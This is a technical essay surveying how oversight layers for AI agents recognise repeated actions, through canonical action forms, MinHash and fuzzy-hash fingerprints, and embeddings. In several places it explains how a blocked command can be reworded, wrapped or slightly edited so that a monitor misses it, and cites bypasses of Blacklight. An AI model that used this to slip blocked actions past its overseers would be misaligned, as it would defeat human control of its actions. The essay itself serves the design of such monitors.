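*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three requests to send the same email. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space after the message and an extra empty field. The system it describes, a control layer between agents and their tools, converts all three into the same bytes and therefore the same hash. The median conversion took 0.42 milliseconds on an ordinary developer's computer, so speed is not an obstacle. In another test, 10,000 requests produced a single hash, but Fatmi's own test program generated them, so the result shows that the method is consistent without showing whether it recognises the variants real agents produce.

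Removing other differences requires knowledge of the tool. VT Code, a terminal coding agent, has hand-written rules for this in its loop guard. A model's request to read part of a file can use any of several names for the same argument, and the guard converts them all to one name before hashing. It also drops page numbers and gives an empty path, `.` and `./` the same form because they all mean the current folder.

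These rules merge more actions than their comments suggest. The path rule also gives that form to `..` and `/`, which normally mean the parent folder and the top of the disk. Dropping page numbers makes an agent working through a long listing seem to repeat itself. Such mistakes would occasionally make a loop guard stop an agent unnecessarily, but they could make a memory that reuses "allow" verdicts let the wrong action through.

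*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, uses more general rules. It sorts lists, ignores capitalization and collapses consecutive spaces or line breaks into a single space. These rules are harmless for many tools, but on a typical Linux machine `Report.txt` and `report.txt` are different files, and in Python the indentation of a line can determine whether a deletion always runs or runs only under some condition. Two programs that differ only in that indentation would get the same standard form. *AgentSentry* uses the form to compare an agent's proposals, and parsing a proposal does not give it permission to run, so a wrong match does not by itself approve anything.

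Shell commands need a real parser, because one line can contain several commands and one command can run another. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a line into separate commands and strips a fixed list of wrappers before checking its permission rules. A rule for `npm test` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit. Anthropic warns that a rule still misses the same program when the agent invokes it in another form, and that the rule "isn't a security boundary". AgentTrust also normalises shell commands.

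Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. If the script contains anything more complicated, such as a variable or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one long argument. This is cautious, but a memory that did the same would be back to exact matching for those scripts.

### CAVA: hashing what an action does

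Stripping wrappers still leaves a piece of text. Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes to replace the text with a description of the action. CAVA (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation) converts each raw action *a* into a tuple of nine fields:

C(*a*) = (*v*, *r*, *e*, *o*, *k*, *S*, *τ*, *u*, *m*).

For A, the blocked deletion from the first section, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value for A |
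|---|---|---|
| *v* | Version of the format | 1 |
| *r* | Kind of software the action came through | tool call |
| *e* | Program or tool | `delete_folder` |
| *o* | Operation | delete |
| *k* | Risk category | data deletion |
| *S* | Systems affected | file store |
| *τ* | Whether someone can undo it | no |
| *u* | Target | `/data/customers` |
| *m* | Details of how the software captured the action | file-tool adapter |

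CAVA then writes selected fields out in a fixed order and hashes them:

F(*a*) = H(canon(C(*a*))).

Here canon is the writing-out step and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. CAVA attaches verdicts and approvals to F(*a*), so an approval should still apply when an action is reworded, but not when its target changes.

Wang tested this on 96 scenarios, each written as a shell command, a tool call, a browser action and a record from a hosted agent, for a total of 384 variants. Wang compared the approach with raw text, which matches only identical strings, and first-token rules, which look at the program name and the word next to it.

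| Test | Raw text | First-token rules | CAVA | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent forms recognised | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 12 variants |
| Different actions kept apart | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 8 pairs |
| Risky actions recognised inside wrappers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 14, with ablations |
| Harmless text with risky words left alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 7, with ablations |
| Same action recognised across runtimes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 16 |

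The raw-text scores in the first two rows follow from the definitions. Comparing text treats any two actions with different text as different, so it can never recognise a reworded action or confuse two actions that differ. Neither comparison method does even the simple tidying that VT Code and Claude Code do, so the test can't show how much of CAVA's advantage needs the full tuple and how much would come from sorting the arguments and stripping a few wrappers.

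The perfect scores also come from very few checks. Even if the twelve equivalent forms were a random sample of real rewordings, twelve successes out of twelve would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 78%. For eight out of eight, the figure is 69%. The sample was not random, because Wang wrote both the scenarios and the system. Some of the checks in the table belong to ablations, which are versions of the system with one component removed, and the paper's scores for these are Wang's predictions, not measurements.

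Wang is open about most of this. He calls the results "regression evidence", meaning they come from the kind of test that developers rerun to check that a change hasn't broken anything. He also acknowledges that CAVA will be more credible once other people write test cases too. Outsiders can run the public test program, but they can't fully check the commercial version, OSuite, because its parsers are private. The results show that the idea works on examples chosen to illustrate it, but how often it would work on an agent's ordinary traffic is still unknown.

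### Which fields to keep

The word "selected" in the definition of the fingerprint hides the hardest decision. In the example from the first section, A is the blocked deletion of `/data/customers`, B asks for the same deletion in plain language, and C deletes the harmless `/data/customers_tmp`. Suppose the parser can read all three, even B. Whether the hashes match then depends only on the fields that go into them:

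| Fields in the hash | A matches B | A matches C |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | yes | yes |
| Operation and reversibility | yes | yes |
| Operation and target | yes | no |
| Tool, operation and target | no | no |
| All fields and the original text | no | no |

Hashing the operation and the target, but not the tool's name, gives the right result in this example. Without the target, the memory would block every folder deletion once it had blocked one. Including the tool's name would make it treat a deletion by a helper agent as unrelated to a deletion by the file tool. For the same reason, CAVA's hash would have to leave out the runtime *r* for the same action to match through a shell and through a browser. Wang's test across runtimes checks only whether the two descriptions are comparable, which is a weaker requirement than equal hashes.

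OSuite merged too many actions when its developers put it into use. It treated similar terminal commands as identical, even when one stayed on the local machine and another reached a live or public system. The developers then expanded the fingerprint to include the action's target, its effect and whether it reaches outside the local machine.

The right choice of fields differs from tool to tool. For a bank transfer, the operation and the receiving account are clearly relevant, but the amount is harder to handle. If the hash includes the exact amount, a blocked transfer of 1,000 euros doesn't match a second attempt at 999. If it leaves the amount out, one blocked transfer also blocks every small routine payment to the same account. Rounding amounts into bands helps, but two nearly equal amounts can still fall into different bands.

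A hash also doesn't show whether one target contains another. Deleting `/data` also deletes `/data/customers`, but the two paths have different hashes, so the deletion looks like a new action. To catch this, the software has to store the old path in readable form, not only as a hash, and check whether the new path lies above it.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes each action with four fields: the capability it uses, its target, its expected effect and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose it, such as a web page or a downloaded script. The capability comes from a fixed vocabulary, so "delete" and "remove" can't become separate entries. In the first section, an engineer's agent and a hijacked agent ran exactly the same command. The last field makes their records differ if the software can tell that an unknown web page prompted one of the two actions.

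That field would be a poor choice for a hash of blocked actions, because the same deletion would look new whenever a different page suggested it. AIRGuard instead keeps a running record of the standardised actions and checks it for risky sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending something over the network. On one set of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.3% to 5.5%. That drop came from the whole guard, including its checks of who had authorised the action, so it doesn't show what the standard form contributed.

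A system can compare actions on more than one set of fields. VT Code's loop guard records a hash of the full standardised arguments and, separately, the file that the agent is reading. It stops an agent that reads the same file five times in a row, unless the agent has asked for at least five different parts of it. A memory of risky actions could return a verdict when a narrow key matches and send the action for a closer look when only a broad key matches.

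The choice can also depend on the verdict. Claude Code does this with variable assignments, the settings a user can place in front of a command. It ignores all of them when checking a command against a blocking rule, but only those known to be safe when checking against an allowing rule. Blocking rules therefore merge more actions than allowing rules do. This seems right for an action memory too, because reusing an "allow" verdict is riskier than reusing a "block" verdict.

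### Different models, different names

Before the software compares operations, it needs to know which names refer to the same one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *OpenClawBench*, when they collected 31,264 runs of the OpenClaw agent across six underlying models. The models could express the same behaviour with different tool names and layouts, so comparing raw names would have confused differences in labelling with differences in behaviour.

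The researchers put all the runs into one schema, with the model's reasoning, its action and the response as separate parts of each step. They then standardized the tool names, first using an exact list to convert known aliases, such as `web_search` to `search` and `shell` to `exec`. Next, they applied cautious pattern rules to other variants, such as names that contain "fetch" or "browse". If a name was still ambiguous, the software kept the existing label. The original text stays in the record, so a person can check or undo a conversion.

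With 13 categories, only 470 of 43,750 steps (about 1%) ended up in the leftover category, but the categories are broad. All 3,107 steps that ran code or shell commands share one category, so a test run and the deletion of a database would be classified the same way. The public version of the data has fields for side effects and targets, but they are empty. Testing a hash of operation and target across the six models would first require extracting those fields from the text of the calls.

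Liu and colleagues also had an easier job than an overseer because they were labelling finished runs, where a wrong conversion would slightly distort a statistic. An overseer has to decide before the action runs, and a new tool or a renamed field can appear at any time. Wang lists changes in other companies' record formats as a known risk for CAVA and proposes lowering confidence in a standard form when fields go missing.

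### What a parser can't reach

Free text is hard to standardise even when the tool is familiar. In an email, for example, the recipient is easy to standardise but the message is not. If the hash includes the message, almost any change in wording makes the action look new, and Yagubyan found that models vary the wording of messages from run to run. If the hash leaves the message out, a harmless greeting and a copy of the customer list get the same hash when sent to the same person.

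B has the same problem, since "remove the customers folder in /data" doesn't follow a formal grammar as a file path does. A language model could extract the operation and the target, but the hashes match only if it gives exactly the same answers each time. If its answers varied between runs, the method would lose its main attraction, which is consistency. A fixed vocabulary makes the model less likely to vary in how it names the operation, but it doesn't help much with targets.

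The standard form of a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. Running `./release-prod.sh` may publish a website, delete old backups or do both. Hashing the file's contents, as OpenClaw does for some approvals, detects changes to the script, but then even an edit to a comment makes the action look new. One command can also do several things, and a single tuple has room for only one operation. For private scripts, Wang recommends a custom parser, a trial run in a sandbox or a human reviewer. Claude Code similarly asks the user when it can't parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

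Researchers also go beyond parsing when they need to know whether two shell commands are equivalent. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) includes a method that runs both commands and gives a language model the commands, their outputs and the task. The model then judges whether the second command accomplishes the task. An overseer could run a suspected deletion only on a copy of the data. The test is also too lenient for an overseer, because a command can accomplish the task and do something else as well.

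### Why no standard form is complete

Better parsers will reduce these limits but can't remove them entirely. Suppose someone had a perfect way to put programs into a standard form. It would always finish running, and it would give two programs the same form exactly when they do the same thing.

For any program *M*, there is a program *Q* that first runs *M* without letting it affect the outside world, and then deletes the customers folder. *Q* does the same as A if *M* eventually stops, but never deletes anything if *M* runs forever. Comparing the standard forms of *Q* and A would therefore show whether *M* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect standard form can't exist.

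This is a case of Rice's theorem. No general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. The usual version of the theorem covers the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves it for the actions that programs perform. An overseer needs this second version because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

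Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the theorem to agents. For any dangerous program, infinitely many others behave identically, if only because a programmer can always add instructions that never run. A finite list of forbidden programs therefore always leaves some of them out. Any automatic guard must either miss some of these equivalents or also block programs that behave differently, and blocking everything is the only simple way to be sure of missing none.

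The result still applies when agents can use only approved tools, if one of those tools is an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent can then pass a dangerous program to the approved tool as data, so a record that the agent ran Python is accurate but almost useless.

Real computers have limited memory and tools have time limits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. With suitable limits, a checker can in principle simulate everything an agent might do, but Franco and Gershenson show that the general problem remains intractable. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) similarly concludes that an error-free checker must run some programs for nearly the whole time limit. With a one-hour limit, some checks will take almost an hour.

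These results apply to the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is not typical. Agents don't write random programs, but most of their commands are plausibly also far from the worst case. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it doesn't have to classify every program in between.

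The theorem also doesn't rule out standard forms for simple tools. A call to `delete_folder` with a full path is not a program, and a short set of rules can cover nearly every way of writing it. Giving agents narrow tools like this may therefore improve an action memory more than improving its shell parser would. But narrow tools also reduce the number of possible standard forms, which makes it easier for anyone who obtains the record to guess the actions behind the hashes. A coding agent can't be limited to such tools, because it has to run the code it writes.

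## What do near-duplicate fingerprints catch and miss?

When an agent rewrites a script, it usually keeps most of the old text, even if no parser can establish that the two versions do the same thing. Near-duplicate fingerprints detect this overlap, so they can still match after a small edit. They work well on long texts, but on short commands they often match harmless commands that look similar and miss reworded repeats.

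### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

The software first cuts each text into short overlapping runs called shingles. With runs of three characters, "delete" becomes `del`, `ele`, `let` and `ete`. It then divides the number of shingles that two texts share by the number that appear in either. This is the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common:

J(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

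In the running example, A is the blocked `delete_folder /data/customers`, B is `remove the customers folder in /data`, and C is the harmless `delete_folder /data/customers_tmp`. A contains 27 different triples. C contains all 27 plus four more (`rs_`, `s_t`, `_tm` and `tmp`), so its similarity to A is 27/31, or 0.87. B contains 34 triples and shares 16 of them with A, mostly from "customers", "folder" and "/data". A and B contain 45 different triples between them, so their similarity is 16/45, or 0.36.

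Any threshold low enough to match B will therefore also match C. Using other shingles doesn't help. If the software splits the text at every space and punctuation mark and compares single words, C scores 0.80 and B scores 0.43. If it compares pairs of neighbouring words, C scores 0.75 and B scores 0.

*On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) describes a trade-off in choosing the length of shingles. Short shingles ignore most of the word order, so with single-word shingles, two texts can score 100% when one is a rearrangement of the other. Long shingles preserve more of the order, but changing a single word affects more of them.

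### MinHash

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow. Leskovec (2025), in *Mining Massive Datasets*, a Stanford course, estimates that comparing every pair among a million documents would take about five days at a million comparisons a second. MinHash, the method Broder introduced, reduces each set to a short list of numbers called a signature:

1. The software hashes every shingle in the text and keeps only the smallest value.
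2. It repeats this with other hash functions, for example 100 in total, to get 100 values.
3. To compare two texts, it counts the positions at which their signatures agree. The share that agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

To see why this works, put the shingles of both texts into one pool. A good hash function in effect puts the pool in random order, so each shingle has the same chance of having the smallest value. If the smallest one occurs in both texts, it is also the smallest in each, and the two MinHash values agree. If it occurs in only one text, the other text has a different smallest shingle and the values differ, ignoring accidental collisions. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the size of the pool:

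Pr[min *h*(*X*) = min *h*(*Y*)] = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*| = J(*X*, *Y*).

The pool for A and C holds 31 triples, 27 of which occur in both, so a single value agrees with probability 27/31. With 100 values, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03 for this pair and 0.05 for A and B.

Broder reports a test on more than 30 million web pages with a threshold of 50%. The test found 12.3 million pages with at least one close match. About 5.3 million of these were in groups of identical copies, which ordinary hashes would also have found. The other 7 million were in groups where some versions differed.

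### Banding

Banding lets a memory find similar records without comparing a new action with every old one. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* values and keeps a separate hash table for each band. Two records become candidates for a match if all *r* values agree in at least one band.

Suppose two texts have similarity *s*. All the values in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*, so the band fails with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

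1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

Leskovec uses 20 bands of five values as an example. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 then becomes a candidate 99.96% of the time, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 does so about 5% of the time. The table applies this setting to A, B and C and to two other pairs of short commands:

| Pair of commands | Shared triples | Similarity | Chance of a match | Should they match? |
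|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 27 of 31 | 0.87 | over 99.99% | no |
| A and B | 16 of 45 | 0.36 | 11% | yes |
| `copy /live /backup` and `copy /backup /live` | 14 of 18 | 0.78 | 99.9% | no |
| `set_access /reports private` and `set_access /reports public` | 19 of 30 | 0.63 | 88% | no |

The 11% is the chance over different choices of hash functions. Once the software has fixed its functions, A and B either always match or never match, so an agent that keeps sending B doesn't face a new 11% risk with each attempt.

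Adjusting the bands moves the cut-off but doesn't change which pairs are more similar. With 50 bands of two values, B would match 99.9% of the time, but so would C, and commands with a similarity of only 0.2 would match 87% of the time. Stricter settings are common in work on training data. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight, which would match C 99.6% of the time and B only 0.4%. Strict bands also miss some pairs that should match. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a collection of old Polish texts, used eight bands of eight and reports that a pair exactly at its threshold of 0.8 had only a 77% chance of becoming a candidate.

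Many systems then check each candidate's similarity and drop those below a threshold. This removes accidental matches but keeps C, which really is similar to A. C would also pass the check in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, which uses character triples by default and shows a threshold of 0.85 in its example settings.

### Why length matters

Replacing a word of *m* characters changes up to *m* + *k* − 1 shingles of length *k*. If a text has *n* distinct shingles and *d* of them give way to *d* new ones, the similarity between the two versions is

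(*n* − *d*) / (*n* + *d*).

Leskovec gives eight to ten characters as a common shingle length. With nine-character shingles, changing an eight-letter word affects up to 16 of them. If 16 change, a script with 2,000 shingles would still have a similarity of 0.98 to the original, but a command with 30 would fall to 0.30.

Long scripts therefore remain recognisable after many small edits. But the similarity depends only on how much text has changed, not on how important the change is. If an agent deleted the one line that checks for a backup before erasing a disk, the original and edited scripts would still be about 98% similar. Even when a match shows that one long script probably came from another, it is weak evidence that both should get the same verdict.

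In a short command, nearly every word matters. Changing "private" to "public" reverses the effect of the access command, and swapping the two folders in the copy command overwrites the live data with the backup. Most of the text stays the same in both cases, so the fingerprint changes little.

*SemHash-LLM* (Fang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines MinHash with weights that favour shingles which are rare in the collection and which a language model treats as important. This could help with AtomCode's batch of commands that all log in to the same server, because the shared login text would count for less. It probably wouldn't help with C. Names ending in `_tmp` are common, so those four triples would get little weight and C would look even more like A.

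### SimHash, ssdeep and TLSH

SimHash stores a single row of bits instead of a list of MinHash values. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, treats each text as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, for example one for each possible shingle. Each bit records which side of a random plane through the origin the arrow falls on. Two arrows separated by an angle θ fall on the same side with probability

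1 − θ/π,

so similar texts agree on most bits. With triples as the dimensions and a 64-bit code, A and C would differ in about seven bits on average, A and B in about 21, and two texts with no triples in common in about 32. The order is the same as with MinHash. SimHash takes up much less space, but according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), MinHash generally performs better at finding duplicates.

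Security researchers use related codes, often called fuzzy hashes, to recognise altered copies of malicious programs. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) lists ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH as the most common and reports that VirusTotal and VirusShare, two services that collect malware samples, use them.

ssdeep divides a file into chunks at places determined by the content, hashes each chunk and joins the short results into one string. If someone inserts a few bytes, the boundaries further on can stay where they were, so most chunks keep their hashes. As *SIREN* (2025) explains, ssdeep then counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the files are effectively identical.

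TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, uses a reversed scale, on which zero is the best possible match and larger numbers mean greater differences. According to the Ruby Toolbox's *TLSH*, three bytes of the code describe the file as a whole and 32 bytes describe its parts. The project's GitHub page gives a minimum input of 50 bytes, which must also be varied enough. A, B and C are 29, 36 and 33 bytes long, so none of them would get a TLSH code.

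Some fuzzy hashes accept short strings. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) applies Nilsimsa, a fuzzy hash based on character triples and originally used to detect spam, to internet domain names. Names that differ in one character get nearly identical codes. This helps spot machine-made variants of a name, but it doesn't help an overseer distinguish `customers` from `customers_tmp`.

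The evidence from malware applies only partly to action memories. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) reports that TLSH groups files with small edits well, but concludes that no method of this kind copes effectively with evasion. It is less clear how fuzzy hashes compare with learned similarity. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) could not directly compare learned methods with ssdeep or TLSH because its dataset contained features extracted from the files but not the files themselves.

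### Blacklight: fingerprints of past queries

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) uses fingerprints for a purpose close to that of an action memory. It is meant to protect image classifiers from attackers who search for a tiny change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture. Such a search usually takes thousands of queries, and many of the submitted pictures are almost identical.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values so that very small changes disappear. It then slides a window, typically 20 values wide, along the image and hashes the contents at each position together with a secret random value. It keeps 50 of these thousands of hashes, chosen by numerical order. If a new query shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any earlier query, from any account, Blacklight flags it.

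Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attack methods on four image-classification tasks. It detected every attack, usually within eight queries. When it also refused flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-positive rate was 0.37% on a million ordinary photographs and 1.74% on video frames, which naturally resemble each other. At these rates, the imaginary system with 999,900 harmless actions a day would produce about 3,700 or 17,400 false flags a day.

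The researchers also adapted Blacklight to film reviews by replacing each word with its embedding before hashing. This version detected all the attacks from three methods, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. Because it combines embeddings with fingerprints, the result doesn't show that fingerprints of the raw text would have done as well.

Blacklight has since proved less robust than these results suggested. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites an attack that bypassed it and reports another of its own. The paper also warns that defences of this kind may flag a harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a more general weakness of comparing each query with past queries one at a time. An adaptive attacker can adjust how far apart the queries are so that no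 pair crosses the threshold.

An action memory is easier to evade than Blacklight was. The image attacks made small changes and observed how the classifier responded, so they relied on similar queries and were much harder to carry out without them. An agent trying to delete a folder needs only one wording that works, and that wording doesn't have to resemble the refused one.

### Results on edited and paraphrased text

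Fingerprints catch copies that exact hashes miss, but how many depends on the material. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed exact duplicates from a language model's web data, then ran MinHash on the remaining 12.7 billion documents and eliminated another 24%. *Wieszcz-XIX* found only 411 groups of duplicates among 298,102 documents, and 322 of those groups were exact. Agent traffic may be closer to the web data, because agents often reuse templates and resubmit edited files, but neither collection consists of agent actions.

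*DecomposeRL* (2026) used MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 to remove duplicates from a set of short factual claims. MinHash caught claims with nearly the same text but missed paraphrased pairs, so the researchers also used embeddings to compare the claims' meaning.

A fingerprint can also miss a passage copied word for word into a longer text, because the surrounding text lowers the Jaccard similarity. After *Wieszcz-XIX* removed near-duplicates, a separate check found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were still at least half contained in the rest of the collection.

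The natural measure for this is containment, the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. With MinHash, the probability that two sets' hashes agree equals their Jaccard similarity. Charikar proved that no hash can do the same for a measure closely related to containment, which divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set. Containment also makes the problem with short commands worse. All of A's triples occur in C, so the containment of A in C is 100%.

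*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) detects copied passages by storing where each fingerprint occurs. The software hashes runs of words, slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. It then looks for chains of matching fingerprints in the same order and at roughly the same spacing in both texts.

The test used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases from each of three collections. A positive case was an edited passage of about half a page placed among unrelated text. A negative case was a document that software had paraphrased, reordered or padded until it no longer shared any passage longer than a sentence or two with the original. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

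| Method | Wikipedia | Research papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.000 | not tested | not tested |
| MinHash with banding | 0.357 | 0.279 | 0.691 |
| Number of shared fingerprints | 0.748 | 0.364 | 0.831 |
| Chains of fingerprints | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Embeddings scored zero because the test counts paraphrases as negatives, and they ranked practically all the rewritten documents above the partial copies. That result is encouraging for an overseer looking for reworded repeats, who would want many of those rewritten documents near the top. MinHash scored below 0.5 on two collections because it compares whole documents, and a rearranged document often resembles the original more than a mixture of copied and unrelated text does.

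The chains did almost perfectly on the task they were designed for. Olsen and colleagues state that the method isn't meant to find extensively rewritten or translated text. The positive test cases were far longer than a typical command, so we can't tell from the scores whether it would find one dangerous line copied into a new script.

### Where fingerprints fit, and what they cost

Fingerprints work well for long text that people and agents reuse with small changes, such as scripts, configuration files, templated prompts and instructions to helper agents. If an agent resubmits a blocked script with a new variable name, its hash won't match the earlier version's, but its fingerprint probably will. The overseer can then show a reviewer or an automatic judge only the changed lines. It should not reuse an "allow" verdict just because the fingerprints match, since the changed line may be the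 dangerous one.

It also makes sense to fingerprint only long scripts or messages within an action, and to compare the operation and target in their standard forms. This distinguishes C from A, though B would still need a parser that can read it.

Storage is rarely a problem. A 64-bit SimHash takes 8 bytes, a TLSH code 35 and a SHA-256 hash 32. A MinHash signature of 100 four-byte values takes 400 bytes, so a million records would need about 400 megabytes, not counting the tables for the bands. Blacklight's fingerprints take 1.6 kilobytes each. Li and colleagues measured 4 to 8 milliseconds to process a small image with a million fingerprints stored, which is slower than looking up one hash but much faster than querying a language model.

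Larger collections need more computing but are manageable. Olsen and colleagues indexed 171 million web pages in under two hours on a computing cluster, using about 570 processor-hours, or 12 milliseconds per page. The *Olmo 3* team split its 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately, which would miss near-duplicates that ended up in different parts. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) cites LSHBloom, which replaces the usual MinHash tables with Bloom filters and runs 12 times faster with little loss of recall.

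An action memory keeps growing, and its records can be very alike. With 20 bands of five values, A has about a 52% chance of matching `delete_folder /data/invoices`, just because they share a tool and a parent folder. If a memory holds thousands of deletions from the same folder, each new one may return a large share of them as candidates to check. *FOLD* (2026) avoids growing tables by linking similar records in a graph and retrieving only a limited number of neighbours for each new text. This limits the number of comparisons, but the closest neighbours by text can still be the wrong ones.

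## Can embeddings recognise the same action in different words?

Often they can. An encoder, the model that turns text into an embedding, is likely to put "remove the customers folder in /data" close to the command that deletes that folder, although the two share few words. But it also puts many different actions close together because they look alike, and the similarity score doesn't show whether a match is the same action or only a similar one. Embeddings are therefore a good way to find earlier cases worth looking at, but a poor way to decide whether an earlier verdict still applies.

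### How an encoder learns to ignore wording

An encoder usually starts as a general language model and then trains on pairs of texts that mean the same thing. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CmdCaliper*, trained one for command lines in a typical way:

1. The software draws a batch of pairs. The two commands in a pair, *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ⁺, do the same thing in different words.
2. The encoder *E* turns every command into a list of numbers.
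3. The software compares each *x*ᵢ with the second command of every pair in the batch.
4. It then adjusts the encoder so that *x*ᵢ moves closer to its own partner and further from the others.

Training tries to make the following quantity, called the InfoNCE loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(*E*(*x*ᵢ)·*E*(*x*ᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*E*(*x*ᵢ)·*E*(*x*ⱼ⁺)/τ) ].

The fraction is the partner's share of the total similarity, and the constant τ controls how much the closest competitors count. Suppose a batch has four pairs, τ is 0.1, and a command has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 to each of the other three. The partner's share is 98%, so training on this command would change the model very little. If one of the three were a lookalike with a similarity of 0.75, the share would be 62%, and training would push the lookalike away.

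That seldom happens, because the batch is a random sample. A command that deletes `/data/customers` will rarely be in the same batch as one that deletes `/data/customers_tmp`. The encoder therefore gets little training in distinguishing two deletions, though it gets plenty in distinguishing a deletion from a download.

### Cosine similarity and the choice of threshold

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

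cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The software treats each of the two lists as an arrow. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and someone who obtains them may be able to reconstruct some of the original text.

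An action memory based on embeddings finds the stored action closest to the new one and counts it as a match if their similarity reaches a threshold. The right threshold depends on the encoder. According to *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a similarity of 0.71 is already a strong match for the encoder BGE-small, while E5-small gives most unrelated pairs about 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92. Developers who switch encoders therefore need a new threshold as well as new embeddings for every stored action.

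Even with one encoder, a single similarity threshold may not suit every record. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (*vCache*, 2025) studied caches that reuse a language model's stored answers for similar questions. In 45,000 samples, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect reuses overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely between stored questions.

vCache therefore learns a threshold for each stored question. When it is unsure, it asks the model anyway and checks whether the new answer agrees with the stored one. From these checks, it estimates the chance that reuse is correct at similarity *s*:

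Pr(correct | *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s* − *t*))).

Here *t* is the similarity at which the chance is 50%, and γ is how sharply the chance rises with similarity. The user sets a maximum error rate, and vCache reuses answers only as often as that limit allows. Compared with other methods, including fixed thresholds, vCache reused up to 12.5 times as many answers and cut the error rate by a factor of up to 26.

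This guarantee would be of limited use to an overseer, because "error" here means disagreement with the model. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a similar cache and found that 62–92% of its reused answers were wrong, about the same share as for the model's own answers. An average error rate also hides rare events. In the imaginary system with 100 risky actions among 1,000,000, a memory that wrongly allowed all 100 would have an error rate of 0.01%, well within a 1% limit.

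### Encoders made for commands

Companies seldom share real command logs because they contain private information. For *CmdCaliper*, six language models wrote 28,520 commands, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a second command with the same purpose for each. The test set had 2,807 commands from recorded attacks, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote counterparts for these too. Each method had to find a command's counterpart among 1,000 others.

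| Method | Parameters | Counterpart among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | none | 75.0% |
| GTE-Large, a general encoder | 0.34 billion | 87.1% |
| GTR-Large, a general encoder | 0.34 billion | 91.3% |
| CmdCaliper, small | 0.03 billion | 89.2% |
| CmdCaliper, large | 0.34 billion | 91.5% |

After training on commands, the small model beat three of the four large general encoders in the study. But the test barely measures how well models handle lookalikes. Huang and colleagues used the 1,000 least similar commands as the wrong answers, to avoid marking a truly similar command as wrong. This made the task easy enough that edit distance, which only counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, succeeded three times out of four.

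Another experiment with CmdCaliper is closer to what an action memory does. The researchers used a fifth of the known commands for each of 55 attack techniques to search for the rest. CmdCaliper ranked a command from the same technique above one from another technique 87% of the time, compared with about 80% for general encoders of the same size. This suggests it can recognise a kind of attack from a few examples. However, it covers only Windows commands, and the researchers warn that heavily disguised commands and nested commands remain difficult.

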